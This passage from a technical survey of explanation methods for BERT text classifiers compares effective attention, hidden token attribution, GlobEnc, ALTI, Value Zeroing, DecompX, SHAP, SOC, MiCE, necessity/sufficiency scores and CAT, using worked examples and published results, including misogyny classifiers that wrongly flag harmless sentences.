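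In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. In raw attention, the heads in the middle layers seemed to attend heavily to the separator token, but this peak disappeared in effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, also found effective attention less tied to the separator when they compared the two on several language tasks, and they recommend using it. The choice makes no difference for a 20-token sentence from a film review, but it could for a full review of 230 tokens.

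Another response is to change the network. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) proposes transformers whose attention weights are harder to replace with alternatives, and reports that they classify text as well as ordinary ones. This is useful for designing a new classifier but not for explaining an existing one.

### Most positions still identify their original word

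Even with unique weights, an attention diagram would be misleading if the hidden states no longer identified the input words at their positions. Brunner and colleagues tested this on 408 sentence pairs from MRPC, a paraphrase detection dataset, with an average of 58 tokens per pair. For each layer, they trained a linear map to recover the original embedding at a position from its hidden state. They then checked which embedding in the same text was closest in angle to the result.

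On texts held back from training, a trained map recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer, compared with 1.7% for random guessing. When compared directly, without a map, the hidden states stayed close to their original embeddings only up to about layer 4. A map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% of the tokens in the last two layers, so BERT gradually changes how it stores a token's identity.

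However, picking one token out of 58 takes less than 6 bits of information, and a hidden state consists of 768 numbers, so a vector could pass this test while containing mostly information about other words. Maps trained to recover neighbouring tokens also had some success, though much less. Measuring how much each word contributes requires a different method.

### From gradients to shares

HTA applies gradient attribution to a hidden state instead of a label score. To explain the hidden state $e_j^l$, at position $j$ after layer $l$, it takes these steps:

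1. Calculate the gradient of $e_j^l$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of each input token. Both vectors have 768 numbers, so this gradient is a table of 768 × 768 derivatives.
2. Reduce each table to a single size, its L2 norm.
3. Divide each token's norm by the total for all the tokens.

The result is token $i$'s share of the hidden state:

$$c_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{i,j}^{l} \rVert_2}{\sum_{k} \lVert \nabla_{k,j}^{l} \rVert_2}, \qquad \nabla_{i,j}^{l} = \frac{\partial e_j^{l}}{\partial x_i}.$$

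Suppose that embeddings and hidden states had only two numbers, and that these were the gradients of the hidden state at "interesting":

$$\nabla_{\text{not}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_{\text{interesting}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Squaring the entries, adding them up and taking the square root gives 3 for "not" and 6 for "interesting". The shares are therefore 33% and 67%.

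This way of measuring a table is called the Frobenius norm. Brunner and colleagues don't specify how they reduced the table to one number, but *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses this norm in its modified version of HTA. The choice can affect the results, because a program that adds up the numbers in the hidden state before differentiating will miss a word that raises one number and lowers another by the same amount.

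Brunner and colleagues chose a norm to measure the absolute size of each contribution. HTA needs no labels, so they could run it on BERT before any fine-tuning and compare its shares directly with attention weights.

The large tables make HTA slow. Modarressi and colleagues needed about two hours to run their version on 256 sentences from film reviews. The other methods in their main comparison took five seconds combined.

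### How much BERT mixes its input

Brunner and colleagues used the same 408 sentence pairs to measure how much of each hidden state came from the input token at the same position.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

After one layer, more than two-thirds of the typical hidden state already comes from other tokens. But a share of 10.7% is still about six times the 1.7% that each of 58 tokens would have if the shares were equal. The shares also depend on the length of the text. They were somewhat higher on CoLA, a dataset whose sentences average 11 tokens, so comparing shares makes sense only between texts of similar length.

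Most words can still be identified after mixing. In the last layer, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions, but the linear map failed to identify the original token at only 7%. So at least about 23% of positions had an original token that was still recognisable even though another contributed more. This is possible because a token can be recovered from a trace, while HTA measures how strongly the whole vector responds to it.

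Most of the context came from nearby words. The closest neighbours contributed the most in every layer measured, although distant words contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs kept more of their own content than words such as "the" and "of". In a sentence about a company's "long-term growth strategy", "growth" contributed to the hidden token at the position of "strategy".

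The CLS token was an exception to the local pattern. It drew mainly on the tokens around the separator between the two sentences, probably because BERT's original training included judging whether one sentence followed another. Fine-tuning changes all of BERT's weights, so these figures may not hold for a sentiment or hate speech classifier.

Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's full story*, extended HTA to individual attention heads, tracing each head's output both to the hidden states it received and back to the input tokens. With this information, an attention diagram can reflect what each position contains by the time it reaches the head.

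### A large share does not explain a label

The HTA shares of the CLS token's last hidden state do not explain the label, even though the classifier calculates its label scores from that vector. A small invented case shows why.

Suppose that this hidden state has two numbers and that the classifier uses only the first as its score $s$. Two words, A and B, have embeddings of one number each. A's gradient is (0, 5) and B's is (1, 0). The norms are 5 and 1, so HTA gives A a share of 83% and B a share of 17%. Multiplying the gradients by the classifier's weights, (1, 0), gives the effect on the score:

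$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_A} = (1,0)\cdot(0,5) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_B} = (1,0)\cdot(1,0) = 1.$$

Only B affects the label. A changes a part of the vector that the classifier ignores.

The same problem arises in a real two-label classifier. Swapping the two rows of its weight matrix $W$ reverses its predictions but leaves every HTA share unchanged. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, raise this objection to earlier methods that stop before the classification head, which turns the CLS vector into label scores. Including the weights for a label solves the problem, but the result is ordinary gradient attribution for that label.

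### What local gradients miss

HTA can also get the mixing itself wrong, because a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose one number in a hidden state equals a word's input up to a maximum of 1, and the input is currently 5. A tiny change to the input has no effect, so the gradient is 0, even though removing the input would lower the number from 1 to 0.

Another problem, which Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues point out in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), is that the gradient ignores the size of the input. If a hidden state is a single number $h = 2a + b$, the gradients are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so HTA gives them shares of 67% and 33%. But if $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 3, $a$ supplies only 0.2 of the total of 3.2. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) likewise treats the gradient as a measure of sensitivity and the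 gradient times the input as an estimate of importance. The version of HTA in GlobEnc multiplies the gradients by the input for this reason. It still relies on a local gradient, so it would also give 0 in the example with a maximum.

Another measurement also conflicts with HTA's finding that tokens mix heavily. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compares the vector that a position keeps from itself with the vector that attention brings in from the context. The comparison includes the residual connection, which adds a position's old vector to its new one. The context vector made up well below 50% of their total length, whereas HTA attributes about 69% of the typical vector to other tokens after one layer.

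Part of the gap may come from how the context vectors are added up. If a position keeps a vector of length 2 and receives four context vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, the four sum to a vector of length 2, so the context's share is 50%. Adding their separate lengths, as HTA does, gives 4, which makes the share 67%. HTA also covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network that processes each position after attention, while Kobayashi and colleagues measured only the attention part. Both figures for mixing in BERT therefore depend on how it is calculated and which parts of the layer are included.

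### Later methods for tracing tokens

Most later methods use the fact that attention adds vectors. They calculate the vector each token adds at a position, which doesn't require a gradient, and combine the results across layers.

| Method | What it measures | How it combines the layers | Explains a particular label |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTA | Response to a tiny change in a token's embedding | Takes the gradient through all of them | No |
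| GlobEnc | Length of the vector each token adds | Rollout | No |
| ALTI | How close that vector is to the combined output | Rollout | No |
| Value Zeroing | Change in a hidden state when one token contributes nothing to it | Examines each layer, or uses rollout | No |
| DecompX | The vectors themselves | Carries them through to the label scores | Yes |

Rollout multiplies the shares from successive layers. Suppose in layer 1 the CLS position takes 20% of its content from "dull", while the position of "dull" takes 90% from itself. If CLS then draws equally on these two positions in layer 2, the share of "dull" becomes 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. This is quick to calculate, but a share doesn't show which numbers in a vector came from "dull". If layer 2 used only the numbers that "dull" hadn't affected, rollout would still give "dull" 55%.

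GlobEnc includes the residual connections and both normalisation steps in each layer but leaves out the direct effect of the feed-forward network. On film reviews, its scores had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with gradient-times-input scores for the correct label, compared with −0.11 for rollout on raw attention. The correlation is limited evidence that GlobEnc is faithful, because it only shows agreement with another explanation method.

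Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, argue that length is a poor guide because a long vector can point away from the result. Their method, ALTI, measures the distance between each token's vector and the output $y_i$ of the attention part of the layer. With $T_i(x_j)$ as the vector from token $j$, the share is

$$c_{i,j} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}.$$

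A token whose vector is too far from the output gets a share of 0. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from film review sentences, BERT's probability for its original label fell by an average of 0.317 using ALTI's scores and 0.174 using GlobEnc's. They acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the transformer and so can't give separate explanations for different labels.

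Value Zeroing, from Mohebbi and colleagues, is a form of occlusion inside a layer. It zeroes the vector that a token would pass on but leaves the attention weights unchanged. It then measures how much the hidden state at another position changes direction. Removing the token from the input would also change the weights, making it harder to tell what caused the difference.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha ... not disgust Anne", in which BERT has to choose between "do" and "does" and only "pictures" determines the answer. Value Zeroing gave such cue words more weight than other measures of mixing. They also blanked out each word in turn and recorded how far the probability of the correct verb fell. In a fine-tuned BERT, these drops matched the scores from both Value Zeroing and ALTI only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.19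 respectively.

Gradients did badly in the layer-by-layer tests. They highlighted the cue words mainly in early layers, although the hidden states encoded singular or plural more clearly in later ones. But these were gradients of the score for the correct verb, so the tests did not directly evaluate HTA. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later used Value Zeroing to trace how several cue words in a text affect a target word's vector.

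### Carrying the vectors through to the label

DecompX avoids rollout by keeping a separate vector for each input token at every position. If $x_{i \leftarrow k}^{l}$ is the part of the hidden state at position $i$ that comes from token $k$, the parts always add up to the full hidden state:

$$x_i^{l} = \sum_{k} x_{i \leftarrow k}^{l}.$$

DecompX passes these parts through every layer and then through the classification head, which turns them into signed scores that add up to the label's logit. In the invented two-word case, A would get a score of 0. DecompX is therefore much closer to SHAP than to HTA in what it measures, although it needs full access to the network.

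As in contextual decomposition, the difficult step is applying a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the sum of the parts, here in the feed-forward network. DecompX divides the function's output by its input and multiplies every part by that ratio. Suppose again that $\sigma$ only turns negative numbers into 0. If the parts are 3 and −2, they add up to 1, the ratio is 1, and both parts stay the same. If the parts are 3 and −4, they add up to −1, the output and the ratio are 0, and both tokens get 0. But removing the second token's part would raise the output from 0 to 3. Shapley values, with 0 standing in for a missing part, would be 1.5 and −1.5. The DecompX scores do add up to the output, but they depend on this rule for dividing it.

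The developers tested DecompX by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far BERT's probability for its original label fell. They averaged the fall over different amounts of masking, and a larger average indicates a better method. They compared DecompX with other methods, including integrated gradients, which is like GradSHAP but uses a single baseline text. Besides SST-2, they used MNLI and QNLI, which contain pairs of texts, and HateXplain, which contains social media posts.

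| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

Leaving out the classification head lowered the DecompX results more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the bias terms. This supports the argument that a method must include the head to explain a label. Modarressi and colleagues did not test HTA, and excluded SHAP because earlier work had found such methods inefficient and unreliable. The results therefore don't show whether DecompX identifies important words better than SHAP.

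Recent work applies the same ideas to language models, which choose the next token from a large vocabulary much as a classifier chooses a label. *DePass* (2025) also splits each hidden state into one part per input token. It multiplies each part of the final hidden state by the output weights for a possible next token, giving scores that add up to that token's logit.

Not all the newer methods include this last step. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares its token scores with those of three other methods, including Information Flow Routes (2024). Information Flow Routes traces contributions backwards through the network, but its scores are never negative and don't depend on which next token is being explained. Like HTA, it can show which words fed into a vector but not which output they favoured.

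## What the methods say when two words matter together

SHAP, SOC, MiCE and HTA can give different explanations for the same text even when each works as designed. Two hypothetical classifiers show why. Each outputs 1 or 0 for a text in which the words *a* and *b* appear side by side among neutral words.

| Words present | Output if either word is enough | Output if both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
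| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *a* only | 1 | 0 |
| *b* only | 1 | 0 |
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 |

A detector that reacts to either of two insults behaves like the first classifier, while one that reacts only to an insult aimed at a particular group behaves like the second.

### Working out the answers

If either word is enough for an output of 1, removing *a* leaves *b* in place and the output stays at 1. Occlusion therefore gives both words 0, although removing both would lower the output to 0. If both words are needed, removing either one lowers the output to 0, so both words get 1.

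The Shapley value of *a* averages its effect without *b* and its effect with *b*. These effects are 1 and 0 for the first classifier, and 0 and 1 for the second, so both words get ½ under either classifier.

SOC also averages the two effects, but the language model that replaces the neighbouring words sets the weights. Suppose that *b* lies in the sampled window, and that the language model puts *b* back with probability $q$ and otherwise chooses a neutral word. With $v$ as the output for the words in parentheses, the SOC score of *a* is then

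$$(1-q)\bigl[v(a) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + q\bigl[v(ab) - v(b)\bigr],$$

which is $1-q$ for the first classifier and $q$ for the second. If $q$ is 0.05, each word scores 0.95 when either is enough and 0.05 when both are needed. The whole phrase scores 1 in both cases. The surplus that Jin and colleagues wanted to measure, the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts, is −0.9 for the first classifier and 0.9 for the second.

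SOC can distinguish the two classifiers only if the language model usually replaces *b*. If it always restores *b*, SOC gives the same word scores as occlusion. If it restores *b* half the time, every word scores ½, as with Shapley values, and the surplus is 0.

An edit that changes the output from 1 to 0 must replace both words if either one alone produces a 1, but needs to replace only one if the classifier requires both. MiCE would not necessarily find these minimal edits. Its gradient-based masking would also need a classifier whose scores change smoothly, because the gradient of an output that jumps from 0 to 1 is 0 almost everywhere.

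| Method | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| SOC, single words | Near 1 and near 1 | Near 0 and near 0 |
| SOC, phrase | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest edit | Changes both words | Changes *a* or *b* |
| HTA | Depends on the hidden states | Depends on the hidden states |

HTA's answer depends on how the network computes its hidden state, which the first table doesn't show because it lists only outputs. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is absent. A network that calculates the hidden state $h = a + b$ and outputs 1 when $h$ is at least 2 needs both words. With both present, HTA gives each a 50% share of $h$. A second network that calculates $h = 3a + b$ and outputs 1 when $h$ is at least 4 has exactly the same outputs, but its shares are 75% and 25%. Lowering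 the second network's threshold from 4 to 1 makes either word enough but doesn't change the shares.

### More than one correct explanation

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets. Such a subset is a set of words that produces the original output by itself, while no smaller part of it does. The first invented classifier has two of these subsets, *a* alone and *b* alone, and the second has only the pair. This is the reverse of the smallest edit, because preserving the output takes only one sufficient set of words, while changing it means disrupting all of them.

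Camburu and colleagues use simple rule-based models so they know exactly how each output arises. One model scores a review 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the output is 0.7. The Shapley values are 0.4 for "nice" and 0.3 for "good", while the minimal sufficient subset is "nice" alone.

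Both explanations are correct. The model used the rule for "nice", but would still have given 0.6 without that word. The Shapley values alone do not show whether the model needs both words or only one. Together, the two explanations show that "nice" is enough and that "good" is redundant here, though it can matter in other texts.

Minimal sufficient subsets can also leave out too much. Another model adds up scores for different aspects of a beer. In a review with an amazing appearance (1), a good smell (0.6) and a bad taste (−0.6), the smell and taste cancel out, so the total is 1. "Amazing" and "appearance" are enough to produce that total, so the subset omits the smell and taste. The Shapley explanation includes them but doesn't make the cancellation clear.

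Two methods can therefore give different answers without either having failed, but sometimes one has. A third model scores only a beer's smell, and gives −0.3 to "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell". The Shapley value of "Tastes" is 0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar", the word that describes the smell. The model attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect, so when the calculation removes "Tastes", the model attaches "horrible" to the smell and the score drops. The high value for "Tastes" comes from those altered texts, and is little help in explaining how the model scored the original.

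### Necessity and sufficiency as separate scores

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, give each word two scores instead of one. Necessity is the probability that replacing the word changes the prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that inserting the word produces the prediction in a text that lacks both. If word $i$ of the text $x$ is $w$, and the classifier $f$ gives the text the label $y$, the definitions are

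$$N = P_{c \sim D_n(x)}\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow w'}) = y' \mid c_i = w,\ f(c) = y\bigr),$$

$$S = P_{c \sim D_s(x)}\bigl(f(c_{i \leftarrow w}) = y \mid c_i = w',\ f(c) = y'\bigr).$$

Here $w'$ is a replacement word, $y'$ is the other label, and $c$ is a text similar to $x$, drawn from the distribution $D_n$ or $D_s$. The arrow means putting a word into position $i$.

A good hate speech detector should give "women" high necessity in "I hate women", since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. It should also give the word low sufficiency, since mentioning women is not hateful.

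The actual procedure is a simplification that does not enforce the conditions on $f(c)$:

1. Mask random sets of words. The sets include the word being scored when estimating necessity, and exclude it when estimating sufficiency.
2. Fill the gaps with a version of the language model GPT-2 trained only on harmless texts.
3. Run the classifier on the results.
4. For necessity, calculate how often the prediction changes. For sufficiency, calculate how often it stays the same, less a baseline. Both are weighted averages. Texts with $k$ of $n$ words masked get a weight of $1/k$ for necessity and $1/(n-k)$ for sufficiency.

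Training the language model on harmless texts prevents "Muslims" from wrongly appearing sufficient. A model trained on hateful posts might write an insult next to the word, and the classifier would then react to the insult.

The necessity and sufficiency scores both differ between the invented classifiers. Suppose a text consists only of *a* and *b*, and every replacement is neutral. To estimate the necessity of *a*, the method masks either *a* alone, with a weight of 1, or both words, with a weight of ½. If either word is enough, only masking both changes the output, so the necessity is ½ ÷ 1½ = ⅓ when the two masks are equally common. If both words are needed, either mask changes the output, so the necessity is 1. To estimate the sufficiency of *a*, the method masks *b*. The sufficiency is 1 if either word is enough and 0 if both are needed.

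Balkır and colleagues found a similar contrast in a real BERT classifier. In "These women disgust me so much", "women" and "disgust" had high necessity (0.99 and 0.96) but much lower sufficiency (0.30 and 0.37). When "Muslims" replaced "women", the necessity of "disgust" fell to 0.20, and "Muslims" had a sufficiency of 1. The classifier needed a combination of words to label the first sentence hateful, but "Muslims" alone was enough in the second.

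### What the scores revealed about identity terms

They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, each with one set of labels for hate speech and another for abuse of any kind. They explained the classifiers' correct predictions on explicitly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a collection of test sentences, and compared the explanation scores with the classifiers' errors on neutral or positive sentences about the same groups.

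| Training data and labels | Women, sufficiency | Women, SHAP | Women, harmless sentences flagged | Muslims, sufficiency | Muslims, SHAP | Muslims, harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | −0.07 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 0.42 | 31% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
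| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 0.89 | 36% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 0.66 | 42% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

The abuse classifiers trained on the Founta and Davidson data have almost the same average SHAP score for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37. But the Founta classifier flagged 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged only 22%. Their sufficiency scores, 0.82 and 0.41, reflect this difference.

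Across the twelve pairs of classifier and group, average SHAP scores still have a correlation of 0.76 with the share of harmless sentences flagged, compared with 0.95 for sufficiency. Sufficiency's correlation is higher partly because of how it is defined. Estimating it means keeping the identity term, surrounding it with harmless text and checking whether the classifier still flags it, which is nearly what the HateCheck sentences test.

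Low necessity should indicate that a classifier reacts to hostile language regardless of its target. The classifiers with the lowest and highest scores fit this pattern. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity scores for both groups (0.54 and 0.65) and flagged 37% of hostile sentences about objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest (0.96 and 0.97) and flagged none of these sentences. The tests also count flagging "You make me sick" as an error because the sentence does not attack a protected group, but flagging it may be correct for a classifier trained to find any kind of abuse.

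The only information the method needs from a classifier is its predicted labels, so it works with any classifier. It also needs a language model and harmless training texts. Balkır and colleagues generated 66,120 altered texts for 120 sentences, which took about six hours on an ordinary processor, but they could reuse the texts for all six classifiers. Using mask tokens instead of generated words left the sufficiency scores almost unchanged but lowered the necessity scores, in one case from 0.54 to 0.19. This is probably because "I hate" followed by a mask still looks hateful, while the language model can complete the phrase harmlessly, as in "I hate surprises".

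### Comparing an edit with a ranking of words

A MiCE edit has no scores, so it can't be compared directly with SHAP or SOC. The simplest way to compare them is to count the original words that the edit removed or replaced, take the same number of top-ranked words from SHAP or SOC, and calculate the overlap.

The overlap between an edit and a ranking can be 0 even when both explanations are correct. If both words are needed for the prediction, the edit may replace *a* while the ranking, which has to break a tie, puts *b* first. If either word is enough on its own, the edit must replace both, but occlusion gives each a score of 0 and may rank them below other words. A low overlap is therefore as hard to interpret here as in the comparison of MiCE's edits with human ones.

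A high overlap between MiCE's edits and a gradient ranking can also be misleading. MiCE uses gradients to choose which words to mask, so some agreement is built in.

Overlap ignores inserted words. Adding "not" before "interesting" can reverse a prediction without removing any word, so there is nothing to compare. In an example from Ross and colleagues, the writer of a passage will meet Ann "at the train station", and the classifier predicts that Ann is travelling by train. MiCE changes the meeting place to "your home on foot", and the prediction becomes "on foot". A ranking of the original words can include "train" and "station", but not "on foot", because MiCE inserted those words.

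An edit is also only one of many that would change the prediction. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) therefore generates several edits and scores each feature by the share of edits that change it. If the prediction depends on having both words, one smallest edit changes *a* and another changes *b*, so each word scores ½. If either word is enough for the prediction, the only smallest edit changes both, so each scores 1.

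The result depends on how credit is assigned for each edit. If the words changed in an edit share one unit of credit, every word in both cases gets ½, as with Shapley values. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) proves that Shapley-based scores and scores based on how often each word changes are equivalent if the edits meet certain conditions. Under those conditions, counting edits can't distinguish the two cases either.

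Mothilal and colleagues also test rankings by restricting which features can change. They allow changes only to a highly ranked feature to test whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, they hold that feature fixed and let everything else change, because a sufficient feature should prevent the prediction from changing.

One study tested SHAP and LIME on 200 test cases from each of three datasets of financial and personal data. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, changing any one of the top three changed the prediction less than half the time. Changing the features outside the top three almost always changed it, but this comparison favours the lower-ranked features because there are 17 of them. The test of sufficiency avoids this problem by holding a top feature fixed and changing the others. On two of the datasets, fixing a top feature hardly ever stopped the prediction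 from changing.

A simple model shows how low-ranked features can matter so much. It outputs 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is at least 0.5, and both inputs are 1. SHAP and LIME measure how much each feature contributes, so they give $x_1$, which has the larger coefficient, the higher score. But the total is only 0.55, so reducing $x_2$ to 0.49 is enough to bring it below the threshold and change the output.

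For text, an editor such as T5 would run the same tests by rewriting only the top-ranked words, or everything except those words. Results from tabular data may not hold for text, because a replacement word can change the meaning of the words around it.

### CAT adds topics to the edit

Contrastive Attributed explanations for Text (CAT) starts from a ranking of words and produces an edit to the text. Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues (2021), in *Let the CAT out of the bag*, also designed it to report which topics the edit adds or removes. For example, when a classifier labelled the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" as science and technology, CAT changed "file" to "tax", which changed the label to business. CAT reported that the edit added the topics entertainment and politics and removed cryptography.

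CAT finds important words with an attribution method such as integrated gradients. It masks one of them, or inserts a mask beside it, and has BERT fill the gap. It then chooses among the results by maximising

$$\lVert \zeta(x') - \zeta(x) \rVert_\infty - \beta \sum_i \mathbb{1}_{|\zeta_i(x') - \zeta_i(x)| > \tau} + \lambda \max_{j \neq y}\bigl\{[f(x')]_j - [f(x)]_y\bigr\} + \eta\, p_{\text{LM}}(x') - \nu\, d(x', x).$$

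The numbers $\zeta_i$ come from separate classifiers for 42 topics. The first two terms favour a large change in at least one topic and changes in few topics overall. The others favour a different label, fluent text and few changed words. If one replacement is not enough, CAT repeats the process on the best results.

This step-by-step search works well when the prediction requires both words, since replacing one is enough to change it. If either word alone is enough to support the prediction, the first replacement may barely change the classifier's scores, so they provide little guidance for the search. MiCE can mask both words at once.

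Chemmengath and colleagues compared CAT with MiCE on 500 texts from each of four datasets, using RoBERTa classifiers. Edit size is the same measure as minimality in the MiCE experiments.

| Dataset | Flip rate, MiCE | Flip rate, CAT | Edit size, MiCE | Edit size, CAT | Fluency, MiCE | Fluency, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Yelp | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 1.09 | 1.04 |
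| DBpedia | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
| NLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.14 | 1.03 |

CAT's edits are less than half the size of MiCE's on every dataset. On datasets with more than two labels, this may be because CAT can choose whichever new label is easiest to reach, while MiCE aims for a label fixed in advance. Yelp reviews have only two labels, so this choice can't explain why CAT's edits there are less than a third the size of MiCE's. CAT's developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful. CAT took about twice as long as MiCE to produce an edit, not counting the time to train MiCE's editor.

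The topics are less convincing than the edits. When CAT changed the colour of a sink from chrome to rust, it listed space as an added topic. Chemmengath and colleagues explain that rust is an important issue in space exploration, but nothing shows that the classifier made this connection. The topic scores come from other models and describe how the text changed, not what the classifier used.

In a user study, 38 people, mostly from technical and business backgrounds, saw a news headline, an edited version and the classifier's label for the edited version, then guessed the classifier's label for the original. They answered five questions for each of four methods: CAT, CAT without topics, MiCE, and MiCE with an untrained editor. People guessed more accurately with CAT than with MiCE and rated CAT higher, especially for being understandable.

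Participants could often guess the topic of a headline just by reading it, and they could rule out the label of the edited version. The study therefore supports CAT as the clearer of the two presentations, but it can't establish which method describes the classifier more faithfully.

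## The methods applied to the same sentences

Attanasio and colleagues ran SHAP and SOC on the same real predictions, where nobody knew the classifier's rules in advance. They also scored the words with plain gradients and integrated gradients, and separately examined attention, effective attention and HTA.

### The classifiers and the settings

They fine-tuned one BERT model on English tweets and another on Italian tweets, both to decide whether a tweet is misogynous.

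| | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Training tweets | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Test tweets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misogynous share of the training tweets | 45% | 47% |
| Macro-F1 | 68.8 | 79.8 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The English classifier wrongly flags 49% of the harmless tweets in its test set.

They used Partition SHAP for SHAP and the code released by Kennedy and colleagues for SOC. For both gradient methods, they used Captum's implementations with default settings, and they multiplied the integrated gradients by the word embeddings.

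They then divided the scores for each text by the sum of their absolute values. This puts the methods on one scale but hides how large the original scores were. A score of 0.5 means half of the total absolute attribution, not a change of 0.5 in the probability. Positive scores favour the label "misogynous".

The SHAP and SOC scores are also not on quite the same scale. The absolute values of SHAP's published scores add up to about 1 for every text, while SOC's add up to between 0.48 and 0.99. The rest of SOC's total was probably assigned to the special tokens that BERT adds to a text, which the published tables leave out.

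### A compliment classified as misogynous

The table below shows the results for "You are a smart woman", which the English classifier wrongly flagged as misogynous. The deletion column gives the change in the probability of "misogynous" when each word is removed.

| Word | Deletion | Gradients | Integrated gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
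| are | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | 0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

"Woman" gets the highest score from both SHAP and SOC. The gap between the two scores, 0.78 and 0.52, is partly due to the scaling. Among the five visible words, "woman" has 79% of the total for SHAP and 67% for SOC.

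Plain gradients also rank "woman" first, but they give "smart" a score almost as high, even though deleting "smart" hardly changes the prediction. Integrated gradients give "woman" a negative score, which would mean that the word made the sentence look less misogynous to the classifier.

### Attention and hidden states for the same sentence

The attention maps for this sentence differed across heads and layers. In layer 3, attention concentrated on "a" in one head but not in another. In layer 10, the first head focused on "smart" and "woman" instead. The maps don't indicate which head to use as an explanation.

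Effective attention looked the same as ordinary attention, as expected, because Brunner and colleagues had found the two identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens. The sentence is too short to test whether effective attention improves on ordinary attention.

In the lower layers of the HTA maps, each word contributed mainly to its own position. In the upper layers, Attanasio and colleagues report a strong contribution involving "smart" and "woman" across the whole sentence, which could mean either that these two words contributed to every position or that every word contributed to these two positions. Either way, HTA gives similar results for the two words, although deleting one has a very different effect from deleting the other. The maps are consistent with "woman" contributing to the position from which the classifier calculates its label, but they could not have shown that it caused the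 error.

Attanasio and colleagues also argue that because HTA and attention show different patterns, attention does not measure how much each token contributes. The difference is weak evidence for this, because HTA adds up all the mixing from the first layer onwards, while an attention map describes one step in one head. The two would differ even if both were accurate.

An Italian example complicates the case against attention. In layer 10, attention focused on a word that was decisive according to SHAP, SOC and deletion, while the hidden token attribution (HTA) map was more spread out. However, a user with no other evidence would not have known to choose that layer.

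### Ann and David in the kitchen

The English classifier also flagged "Ann is in the kitchen", with a probability of 0.53. When Attanasio and colleagues changed the name to "David", the probability fell to 0.14.

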